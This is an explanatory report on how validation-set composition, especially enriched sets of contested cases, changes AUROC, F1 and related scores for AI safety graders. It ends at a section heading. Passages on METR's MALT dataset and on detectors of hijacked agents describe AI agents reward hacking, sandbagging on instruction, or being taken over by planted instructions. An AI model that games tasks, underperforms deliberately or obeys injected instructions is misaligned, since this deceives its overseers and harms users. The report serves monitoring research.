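# What AUROC and F1 mean when a safety grader is validated on contested cases

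## What do AUROC and F1 measure, and what is an enriched validation set?

A safety grader, also called a judge or an autograder, is an automated system that labels or scores another AI system's output as harmful or harmless. It is usually a language model following written instructions or a smaller classifier trained for the task. Before relying on a grader, developers compare its results with human labels on a validation set, often a few hundred outputs, and report how well they match. Two common measures are F1 and AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Both depend on the validation set as well as the grader, and many validation sets are deliberately different from the outputs the grader will be used on.

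### What a grader does and how people check it

The instructions to a grader can be very short. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of safety behaviour across languages, used several language models as graders. Each model was given a question and an answer and told to reply only YES if the content was harmless or NO if it was harmful or violated ethical standards. Refusals and incoherent text counted as safe, and a majority vote decided the label.

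Automated graders have taken over much of this work because people are slow and expensive, and because there can be a lot of material to label. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov et al., 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, tested automated graders on four benchmarks that experts had already graded. In several cases a model with a single rubric was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) studied how often OpenAI's models misbehave across about 1.3 million conversations, and used a language model for all the labelling.

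Social media companies are making a similar change, and a dispute at Meta helps show why checking a grader is hard. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the *Guardian* that the AI systems replacing human moderators often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans, on average, when enforcing against violating content. Both accounts could be accurate, since the systems could make fewer mistakes on average but more on difficult cases.

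To check a grader, researchers compare its verdict on each output with a reference label, which is a human or adjudicated verdict. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, call a collection of prompts, responses and such labels a golden set. The simplest way to build one is to draw outputs at random. For *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations that include images, the researchers drew 300 interactions at random from their main evaluation. The grader's safety verdict matched the manual one in 269 of them, or 89.7%. That figure does not show how many of the other 31 were missed harms and how many were false alarms, which have very different consequences.

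### The confusion table and F1

A confusion table separates false positives from false negatives. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives enough detail to fill one in. Human annotators labelled 100 responses that the paper's grader, GPT-4o-mini, had flagged as unsafe and 100 that it had passed. They disagreed with the grader on 14 of the 200.

| | Humans: harmful | Humans: harmless | Total |
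|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 99 (true positives) | 1 (false positive) | 100 |
| Grader passes | 13 (false negatives) | 87 (true negatives) | 100 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of harmful outputs that the grader flags, here 99 of 112, or 88%. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes, here 87 of 88, or 99%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, here 99 of 100, or 99%. Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are harmful. It depends only on the human labels, and in this sample it is 112 of 200, or 56%.

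F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. In terms of the table,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 198 / (198 + 1 + 13) = 0.93,

where TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two ingredients. A grader with 99% precision that caught only 10% of harmful outputs would have an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average of those two figures is above 50%.

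The F1 formula does not include true negatives, which Collot and colleagues regard as a fatal flaw when the aim is to compare how often different models misbehave. If the sample above had held 8,700 correctly passed outputs instead of 87, the grader's false alarm rate would be far lower, but F1 would still be 0.93.

### AUROC as a count of pairs

Many graders produce a score, such as an estimated probability of harm, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. F1 describes the grader at that one threshold. AUROC uses the whole ranking. Here are ten invented outputs, four of them harmful (H) and six harmless (–), in order of score:

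| Score | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label | H | H | – | H | – | – | H | – | – | – |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. For example, four harmful and six harmless outputs make 24 pairs of one harmful and one harmless output. The harmful outputs at 0.97 and 0.91 each score above all six harmless ones, which adds 12. The one at 0.76 scores above five, which adds 5. The one at 0.41 scores above two and ties with a third, which adds 2.5. The total is 19.5 out of 24, an AUROC of 0.81.

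AUROC is named after another way to calculate the same number. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a set of tutorials, describes moving the threshold from one end of the scale to the other and recording the true positive rate (sensitivity) and the true negative rate (specificity) at every step. Those points trace the receiver operating characteristic curve, and AUROC is the area under it. The area is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

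With a threshold of 0.7, the grader in the example flags four outputs, three of them harmful, and its F1 is 0.75. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 adds two false alarms and reduces F1 to 0.60. Raising it to 0.9 removes every false alarm but misses half of the harmful outputs, so F1 is 0.67. AUROC is 0.81 in all three cases because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Developers therefore can't use it to choose one, and two graders with the same AUROC can perform quite differently at the threshold a developer uses.

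AUROC also needs scores to rank. A grader that answers only YES or NO gives only one point on the ROC curve. *CLSGen* (2026) presents a method for training language models to give both a probability and an explanation. For models that stated their predictions in words, it reports precision, recall and F1 instead of AUROC because probabilities could not be extracted.

### Natural for which use?

The natural distribution is the population of outputs that a grader will score in a particular use. A grader with several uses can therefore have several natural distributions, and these can be very different.

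Williams and colleagues, for example, put the rate of harassment by GPT-5.4 in ordinary ChatGPT traffic at 63.4 cases per 100,000 assistant turns, or about 0.06%. On OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real user prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, 21.0% of the same model's responses in that category were unsafe. That is more than 300 times the rate in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its set of challenging prompts are "not representative of average production traffic", and it separately forecasts about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for that traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning and extends it to prompts that attacker models wrote to break through a model's refusals.

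The natural population depends on what the grader is used for. For a grader that scores red-team attacks (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output), it is the attacks rather than a random sample of chat. For a grader that sees only what an earlier system has flagged, it is the flagged responses. In the sample from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, human annotators found harm in 99 of the 100 responses the grader had flagged and in 13 of the 100 it had passed, so almost every response reaching a second grader placed behind the first would be harmful. "Production traffic" also needs a definition. Williams and colleagues, for example, left out enterprise accounts, temporary chats, traffic from software developers and any conversation with a file attached.

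### Enriched sets and contested cases

An enriched set is a validation set in which some kind of case is more common than in the natural distribution. Sets are usually enriched to avoid having to label a very large random sample. At 63.4 cases of harassment per 100,000 turns, a random sample of 1,000 turns would contain less than one case on average, which is too few to estimate sensitivity. *Workerville* (2026), a study of agent safety in organisations, therefore set a target in advance of 100 safe and 100 unsafe records for each of its three validation sets, and continued sampling until it reached that target.

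Medical researchers use "enriched" in the same sense. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a study of how well doctors read scans, used all 129 eligible malignant cases and 129 randomly chosen benign ones. The researchers note that this design makes their estimates more precise but limits how far any measure that depends on prevalence will generalise.

Both of those sets over-represent the rarer class, but this report is mostly about sets that over-represent contested cases. A contested case is an output that scores close to the threshold, or one on which graders, human raters, or a grader and a human disagree. Such cases are easy to find because graders often disagree. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, report high disagreement across subjects, safety criteria and languages. They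 also found that language models were less reliable at spotting problems in advice on regulated matters such as finance than at recognising overt harm such as violence.

Researchers who want contested cases generally start by dividing the outputs into strata, which are groups defined before anyone labels the cases, such as all outputs on which two graders disagree. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents act under risk, used a panel of five graders and sampled from items on which the panel was unanimous, had a majority or split. Of the 84 items that people reviewed for the safety of an agent's actions, 46 had only majority support. Other samples favour contested cases much more heavily. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tests whether AI tutors give in to students' mistakes, used human review for all 530 outputs on which two graders had disagreed and only 100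 on which they had agreed, so contested cases made up 84% of the human-labelled set.

Disagreement between human labels can serve the same purpose. One dataset in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) has two human labels for each item, one under a strict reading of the rules and one under a lenient reading. The researchers called an item ambiguous when its two labels differed, and included 150 ambiguous items and 150 clear ones. They chose this definition because it does not depend on the graders being tested.

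*MUSE* (2026), which presents a platform for safety testing, stratifies its sample by the grader's own verdicts. It acknowledges that the raw agreement rate therefore does not represent the population, and it reports an adjusted rate. Such adjustments use sampling weights, which count each labelled case in proportion to the number of natural cases it represents.

### How the same grader gets different scores

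Two teams can test the same grader, with the same instructions and threshold, and get different scores because their validation sets differ. The sets may differ in their share of harmful cases, in how hard the cases within each class are, or in the quality of their labels. Small changes to the ten outputs above can produce each of these effects.

| Validation set | Prevalence | AUROC | F1 at threshold 0.7 |
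|---|---|---|---|
| The ten outputs | 40% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Ten copies of each harmless output | 6% | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Only outputs scoring between 0.4 and 0.9 | 33% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Harmless output at 0.84 relabelled harmful | 50% | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Copying every harmless output ten times multiplies the false alarms by ten and leaves the number of correct flags unchanged, so F1 drops by more than half. AUROC stays the same, because each harmful output still scores above the same fraction of the harmless ones. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that, in general, AUROC depends only on the distributions of scores within the two classes, not on the classes' relative size.

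AUROC can still change from one validation set to another, as the third row of the table shows. Keeping only the outputs with middling scores removes the harmful cases that the grader easily recognised and the harmless ones that it easily dismissed. AUROC falls to 0.44, which is worse than guessing, although the grader gives every remaining output the same score as before. Prevalence also changes a little, but AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so the whole fall comes from the change in the mix of cases within each class.

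In the last row, a reviewer has changed their mind about one output, and the grader scores much higher on both measures. Reviewers are most likely to change their minds about outputs that are hard to judge. In *AURA-Eval*, the human raters agreed with one another 88.9% of the time on the action-safety items, more than half of which had divided the panel of graders.

Selecting contested cases can cause all of these effects at once. It removes the easy cases and leaves the ones whose labels are hardest to settle. It can also raise or lower prevalence sharply. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, for example, the human reviewers judged 520 of the 530 disagreements to be sycophantic.

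## How do contested cases come to dominate a validation set?

Human labels cost money, and if outputs are sampled at random, most of the labels go to cases that nobody would dispute. Teams therefore choose which outputs to label, and most of their selection rules favour cases that are hard to judge. Every rule also leaves some cases out, and a grader's mistakes on those cases will not affect its scores.

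### Why a random sample wastes labels

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania and five in 10,000 contain signs of suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT answers some of those messages well, so harmful replies are rarer still.

Using malicious prompts produces fewer failures than one might expect. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested seven models on 6,000 prompts, 53% of which were labeled malicious. Only 509 of the prompts (8.5%) made at least one model fail, and only 18 made all seven fail.

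Most cases are also easy to judge. When several language models labeled a public safety dataset for *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a safety test for models that process sound and video, a panel of five graders split three to two on 8.3% to 11.6% of cases, depending on the question.

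In *AURA-Eval*, human labels contradicted the graders far more often on contested cases. When all five graders agreed about the safety of an agent's action, the human reference label contradicted them on 1 of 38 items. When only a majority agreed, it contradicted the majority on 17 of 46. Three people labelled each item, so finding an error took 114 individual labels among the unanimous items and about eight among the others.

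Researchers also have reasons other than money to focus on contested cases. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) argue in *PluriHarms* that existing safety datasets contain too many extreme cases and so obscure the ambiguous ones, where systems are most likely to fail.

### Disagreement between graders

One way to find contested cases without human labels is to run two or more graders on every output and give people only the cases where the verdicts differ. *Omni-SafetyBench*, for example, sent every three-to-two split to manual review.

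This rule leaves out the errors that graders share. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* reviewed 100 random agreements and overturned 10, each time because both graders had passed a sycophantic answer. Agreements usually far outnumber disagreements, so even a low error rate among them can account for many of a grader's mistakes.

Whether a case is contested also depends on who is on the panel. People labelled 243 items for *AURA-Eval*, covering three kinds of judgement. The panel of five graders was unanimous on 86 of them. A panel of three of those graders was unanimous on 122 of the same items, because it had fewer chances to disagree.

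Some teams remove ambiguous cases instead. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents safety filters for AI agents, kept a test item only if at least four of seven models agreed on its label. Seven clear votes always give one side at least four, so this rule can remove only items on which some model gave no clear verdict. Requiring all seven to agree would remove many more hard cases and probably raise any grader's scores.

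### Disagreement between people

Selecting cases on which people disagree requires at least two human labels for every candidate, so it saves little money at the start. It can still help a team decide which cases to send to an additional expert. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, raters disagreed on 143 of 525 prompt-response pairs, and a fifth rater settled the disputes. That rater judged 57 of the 143 harmful, or 40%, compared with 17.5% of the pairs on which the raters had agreed. The prevalence of harmful pairs would therefore be more than twice as high in a validation set of only the disputed pairs as in one of only the rest.

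The rule leaves out cases where every rater makes the same mistake, and the cases it selects depend on who the raters are. The *DisaBench* annotators gave their highest harm ratings to categories that matched their own experience of disability, so a different group might have disputed different pairs.

Raters can also disagree because one has a lower threshold for harm. In a check of 1,050 pairs for *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, one annotator marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103. The published figures imply that they disagreed on 78 pairs, and that only the first annotator saw harm in 68 of those. Many of those pairs may have been contested because the annotators had different thresholds, rather than because the responses were unusually hard to understand.

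### Scores near the threshold

If a grader gives scores, a team can find contested cases with that grader alone by labelling the outputs closest to its threshold. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule to build a dataset of difficult prompts, mainly for training safety classifiers. They trained three classifiers on a tenth of an existing dataset, averaged their estimates of the probability of harm for each remaining prompt, and kept the prompts whose average was between 0.35 and 0.65.

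The selected prompts were difficult for people too. The new human labels contradicted the dataset's original ones on 27.5% of the prompts. When several annotators labelled the same prompt as safe or harmful, their Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

This rule misses confident mistakes. In the previous section's example of ten outputs, the grader's two errors at a threshold of 0.7 are flagging a harmless output that scores 0.84 and passing a harmful one that scores 0.41. A team that labelled only the outputs scoring between 0.6 and 0.8 would see two cases, both of which the grader got right.

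Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, with intended harm levels from 0 (completely benign) to 1 (unambiguously harmful). They then selected 150 prompts by level, aiming for 84% between 0.3 and 0.7 and only 1% at each extreme. When 100 people rated every prompt, they disagreed most between levels 0.4 and 0.8. The selection was therefore centred slightly too low to match the range of greatest disagreement, with a target of only 5% for level 0.8, the same as for level 0.2.

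### Cases that a current system got wrong

Hard cases can also come from a system's past failures. OpenAI uses such cases to test the models that write responses, rather than the graders that score them. It describes the examples in its tests of sensitive conversations as "adversarially selected for high likelihood of eliciting undesired responses". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that its Production Benchmarks, a wider group of tests, were built around cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally. The addendum and the document quoted above both warn, as do OpenAI's newer system cards, that the error rates do not represent production traffic.

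OpenAI also estimated how much an update to GPT-5 had reduced failures in actual use, which allows a rough comparison with the selected cases:

| Subject | Previous model, compliant on test | Updated model, compliant on test | Fall in failures on test | Estimated fall in failures in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
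| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

In two of the three areas, failures fell by more on the test than in use. This may be because a model scores unusually low on a test built around its own failures, so a later model can score much higher just by failing on different cases. OpenAI similarly writes in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that older models' lower refusal rate on a jailbreak test is expected, because the attacks were designed to defeat earlier models. The comparison in the table is imprecise, however, because the figures for actual use are estimates and the one for self-harm and suicide also reflects other new safeguards.

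If a team fills a validation set with its current grader's mistakes, that grader will have an accuracy of zero on that set. A new grader that is no better overall could score well because it makes different mistakes. The set would also leave out every case the current grader got right, so the team couldn't tell whether the new one fails on those cases.

Researchers can also create hard cases from scratch. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for harm graders, combines harmful responses with specially designed harmless ones, because harmless responses often meet some but not all of the criteria for harm. Human reviewers checked that the harmful responses strictly met the criteria. The borderline cases are therefore mostly harmless, which probably makes the benchmark a harder test of false alarms than of missed harm.

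### Cases that something has already flagged

Flagged outputs are more likely to be harmful than randomly sampled ones, so over-sampling them is a simple way to collect positives. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* labelled equal numbers of flagged and passed responses to avoid a sample dominated by safe ones. Over-sampling flagged outputs leaves fewer labels for the outputs the grader passed, which is where its missed harms are. Some teams label only flagged outputs and so find none of the missed harms.

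A search can also flag cases. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, built the MALT dataset to test monitors, graders that look for bad behaviour in records of AI agents at work. To find reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its task, METR looked for anomalous scores, searched for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and used an automated classifier. People then reviewed every example. This method would miss an agent that cheated but got an ordinary score, used none of the search terms and was not flagged by the classifier.

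METR found no natural examples of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, so it instructed models to sandbag. It acknowledges that many of these examples are obvious and that real agents might be subtler. Of the 2,690 runs people reviewed, 1,676 (62%) contained a behaviour of interest, and METR warns that this frequency is not a meaningful base rate. The best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging on the reviewed runs. The same monitors could score lower in use, because enriching a set with flagged runs can favour obvious cases over contested ones.

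Cases can also drop out after selection. *MUSE* sampled 170 responses, but a content filter had blocked 30 of them, leaving the grader without a valid verdict, so the comparison with human labels used the remaining 140.

### An audit that combined several rules

*Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, a blog post from June 2026, describes a small audit that used several of these rules together. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on narrow harmful material, such as risky financial advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers commonly measure it by having a grader score each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

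The author took a published model trained on risky financial advice, generated 400 new responses and had three graders score them:

| Grader | Responses counted as misaligned | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 39 of 396 | 9.85% |
| GPT-OSS | 23 of 400 | 5.75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 400 | 0.50% |

The highest rate is almost 20 times the lowest, although the graders scored the same responses. The paper that introduced the model reported a rate of about 21.5%. That figure came from different responses and an older version of GPT-4o that the author could no longer use, so the difference may not be due entirely to the grader.

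These rates do not show which grader was right, so the author labelled 100 responses by hand, favouring those that a grader had flagged, that the graders disagreed on, that scored near the threshold or that looked suspicious. A random 100 would have contained few useful cases. The counts in the table imply that at least 336 of the 400 responses were not flagged by any grader, and a random 100 would have included an average of 0.5 responses that Llama flagged.

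GPT-4o had high precision against the author's labels but missed some misaligned responses. GPT-OSS was more conservative, and Llama was so conservative that it was almost unusable at the same threshold. The author warns that the enriched sample is not a population estimate, that the labels are not ground truth, and that the audit covered only one model and one annotator. The selection also makes it hard to know how many misaligned responses all three graders missed, because it favours responses that had already attracted attention.

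The author published a spreadsheet containing the human labels and the graders' scores for all 400 responses. In principle, a reader could use it to group the responses into strata, such as those that every grader passed and those on which the graders split, then count how many in each stratum the author labelled to get approximate sampling weights. This reconstruction would be imperfect because the reader can't tell from the scores which other responses the author might have found suspicious.

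It would also fail for any stratum that had no human labels. The post proposes a larger project in which people would check only disagreements and near-threshold cases, so no one would check the responses on which the graders confidently agreed.

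## How does the share of harmful cases change F1 and AUROC?

In the first section's example of ten outputs, copying every harmless output ten times cut the grader's F1 by more than half and left its AUROC unchanged. A short formula gives a grader's F1 for any share of harmful cases, as long as the mix of easy and hard cases within each class stays the same.

### F1 at different prevalences

Let p be the prevalence, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless outputs that the grader flags (one minus specificity). As shares of the whole set, the true positives are ps, the missed harms are p(1 − s) and the false alarms are (1 − p)f. Putting these into F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) gives

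F1 = 2ps / (ps + (1 − p)f + p).

The table describes a hypothetical grader that catches 85% of harmful outputs and flags 5% of harmless ones. The last row uses the rate of harassment in ordinary ChatGPT traffic given earlier, 63.4 cases per 100,000 turns.

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | F1 of a grader that flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
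| 1% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.06% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The grader makes the same decisions about the same kinds of output in every row. In 100,000 turns at the harassment rate, it would flag about 54 harmful turns and 5,000 harmless ones.

The last column gives a baseline, the F1 of a grader that flags everything. This grader has s = 1 and f = 1, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). A grader can therefore reach an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced set with no ability to recognise harm, and a higher F1 on a mostly harmful set. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, 520 of the 530 disagreements are sycophantic, so a grader that flagged all 530 would have an F1 of 0.99.

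Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives a general version of the formula and points out that it can convert results from one prevalence to another. Williams tested a classifier on 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative cases, then used the results to predict its precision on a set with only 500 positives. The prediction closely matched the actual result. The conversion needs both s and f, so an F1 score alone is not enough, but a reader who has precision, sensitivity and prevalence can calculate f.

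### When prevalence changes the ranking

If prevalence lowered every grader's F1 equally, F1 would still be safe for comparing graders on one set. It doesn't, because a grader with many false alarms loses more as harm becomes rarer. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, a report on a safety classifier from the company Reflection, provide an unusually clean example. They scored seven models on public benchmarks, then duplicated randomly chosen cases from the smaller class until harmful and harmless cases were equal in number, and scored the same decisions again. These are the five best models on one benchmark of assistant responses, WildGuardTest:

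| Model | F1 at 12% prevalence | F1 at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.902 | 0.923 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.897 | 0.933 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.893 | 0.934 |
| Iris Content Guard | 0.892 | 0.945 |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 0.876 | 0.959 |

The order reverses completely because Shieldstral catches more harmful responses than Qwen but also flags more harmless ones. Solving the F1 formula for these two rates implies that Qwen caught roughly 86% of harmful responses and flagged 0.7% of harmless ones, while Shieldstral caught about 95% and flagged 3%. When half the responses are harmful, Shieldstral's extra catches affect F1 more than its extra false alarms do, but the false alarms matter more when few responses are harmful. At these rates, the two models would have the same F1 if about 19% of responses were harmful. At 1%, Qwen's F1 would be about 0.67 and Shieldstral's 0.38.

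### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Sensitivity depends only on the harmful cases in a set, and specificity only on the harmless ones. Adding more randomly chosen harmless cases therefore leaves sensitivity unchanged and makes the estimate of specificity more precise. AUROC also stays the same, for the reason given in the first section. Prevalence still affects how precise the estimates are. A set of 1,000 outputs with 1% prevalence has ten harmful cases, so each one moves the measured sensitivity by ten percentage points.

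Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Youden's J, an older statistic from diagnostic testing, is their sum minus one, or s − f. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the two always rank graders in the same order. The grader in the first table has a balanced accuracy of 0.90 and a J of 0.80 in every row, and the grader that flags everything has a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and a J of 0.

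Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a grader that will compare how often different models misbehave. One of their examples comes from a safety task, with 1,000 labelled outputs and a prevalence of 8.3%:

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| Harmless outputs flagged, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
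| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Grader B has the higher F1, but grader A has the higher balanced accuracy. The F1 ranking depends on the share of harmful cases in the set. With the same error rates, grader A would have the higher F1 if more than about 11.5% of the cases were harmful. On a balanced set, F1 would be 0.80 for grader A and 0.69 for grader B.

Collot and colleagues regard A as the better grader because it preserves more of the true difference between two models' rates of harm. If the true rates differ by some amount, the rates that a grader measures will differ, on average, by J times that amount, and J is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B.

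That argument leaves out sampling noise, which grader A's extra false alarms increase. Suppose the two models' true rates of harmful responses are 2% and 4%. Grader A would flag about 15.7% and 17.0% of responses, and grader B about 8.5% and 9.5%. A's gap is larger, but its measurements vary more from sample to sample, so B would need slightly fewer responses to detect the difference. When harm is this rare, the grader with the higher J isn't always the better one, even for the purpose Collot and colleagues have in mind.

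Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 scenarios. Each had five models, with true rates of harm between 1% and 50%, and three graders. They drew each grader's sensitivity and false positive rate at random between 0 and 1. The best grader was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. They then checked how often each measure, calculated on a separate labelled set, would have led a team to choose that grader.

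| Measure used to choose | Best grader chosen | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 (average of the F1 for each class) | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Balanced accuracy also produced the smallest loss when harmful cases made up only 0.5% to 5% of the labelled set. The paper is inconsistent about sample size, giving 800 labelled cases in the main text and 2,000 in the appendix, but balanced accuracy did best at every size tested in further runs.

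The advantage is probably smaller in real choices. The simulation drew both rates uniformly, so half of its graders flag harmless outputs more often than harmful ones, and in one scenario out of eight all three do. A grader that flags nearly everything can have a high F1, so a simulation with many such graders makes F1 look especially bad. A team choosing between three competent graders would be less likely to be misled by F1 in this way.

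### What prevalence independence assumes

Collot and colleagues describe balanced accuracy as independent of prevalence. This is true if the grader's score distributions for harmful and harmless outputs both stay the same when prevalence changes.

Researchers have disagreed about how often that condition holds. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned that true and false positive rates may shift if a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting’s On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that the condition is realistic in some fields. An epidemic, for example, increases the number of infected people without changing the symptoms of infection. They accepted that the condition can fail in other fields, such as phone fraud detection, where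 legitimate customers include businesses and teenagers. These groups use their phones differently, and their numbers may grow at different rates.

Safety grading looks more like phone fraud. Harmful outputs include threats and bad financial advice, and some kinds are much easier to recognise than others. A change in a product or its users can make one kind more common without affecting the rest.

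Choosing contested cases deliberately breaks the condition. Figures from *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) show how much this can matter. They tested detectors that read records of AI agents at work for signs that an attacker's planted instructions have taken over. One detector caught 77% of the hijacked sessions. It wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of harmless sessions that the benchmark classes as hard. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 0.83 if all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 0.69 if all of them are hard, whatever the prevalence.

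Balanced accuracy is a good way to compare results from two sets that differ only in their share of harmful cases, but it does not make a set of contested cases comparable with ordinary traffic.

### Why a high AUROC can come with mostly false alarms

Even when the condition holds, a stable measure such as AUROC doesn't show what share of the grader's alerts are correct, which its users need to know. The same detector had an AUROC of 0.879 on a test set in which about half the sessions were hijacked. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that if 2% of sessions were hijacked, the detector would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, of which about 15 would be correct, a precision of 0.076. At a rate of 0.1%, precision would be 0.004. AUROC would still be 0.879 at both rates.

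They also examined eleven published evaluations of similar detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the cases in the test sets that mixed both classes, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect with real data from finance. Their detector looked for sudden price moves in order to find the times of official economic announcements, which they could check against the published calendar. They ran it on three groups of dates:

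| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 1.00 |
| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 0.91 |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 10.5% | 0.18 |

Someone who had tested the detector only on the first two groups might have expected a precision of about 0.955 on the third. The standard formula, with that group's prevalence and sensitivity, predicts 0.177, close to the measured 0.183. When most dates had an announcement, the detector's precision was 91% despite a very poor false positive rate of about 36%. A validation set with few harmless cases can hide a high false positive rate in the same way.

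Balanced accuracy has a related weakness. It can favor a grader whose extra false alarms far outnumber the extra harmful outputs it finds. In another of Collot and colleagues' examples, grader A caught 25% of harmful outputs and flagged 2.5% of harmless ones, while grader B caught 20% and flagged none of 800 harmless ones. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.61 to 0.60. But if 10 of 1,000 outputs were harmful, A would find 2.5 of them on average and raise about 25 false alarms. B would find two on average and, if its false positive rate is close to zero, raise hardly any false alarms. A team that reviews every flag by hand would usually prefer B. Collot and colleagues advise looking at the error rates for each class as well as the single score.

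### Precision-recall curves

People often respond to this problem by replacing AUROC with AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity as the threshold varies. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, gives the usual reason, which is that a low false positive rate can still produce many false positives when there are very many harmless cases.

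Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on prevalence, so it has the same problem as F1 on an enriched set: a value measured on a half-harmful validation set applies only to traffic that is also half harmful. For the detector with an AUROC of 0.879, Abbasi and colleagues put AUPRC at 0.52 with a 10% attack rate, 0.23 with 2% and 0.16 with 1%. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, warns that average precision, a standard estimate of AUPRC, is not comparable between datasets with different prevalence.

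In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that AUPRC is generally better when positives are rare. They prove that correcting a single ranking mistake, in which a harmless case scores just above a harmful one, raises AUROC by the same amount wherever it occurs in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more when it is near the top. The choice of metric should therefore depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare positives are. They recommend AUROC when nobody yet knows how a model will be used or when missed cases are very harmful, and AUPRC when false positives are the main problem and fairness between groups is not a concern.

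McDermott and colleagues show that choosing models by AUPRC can favour improvements for groups in which positives are common. If a safety grader covers several languages, a team that selects it by AUPRC could get better performance in the language where harmful outputs are most common and little improvement in the others.

They also found 424 publications claiming that AUPRC is better under imbalance. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

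### Sensitivity at a fixed low false positive rate

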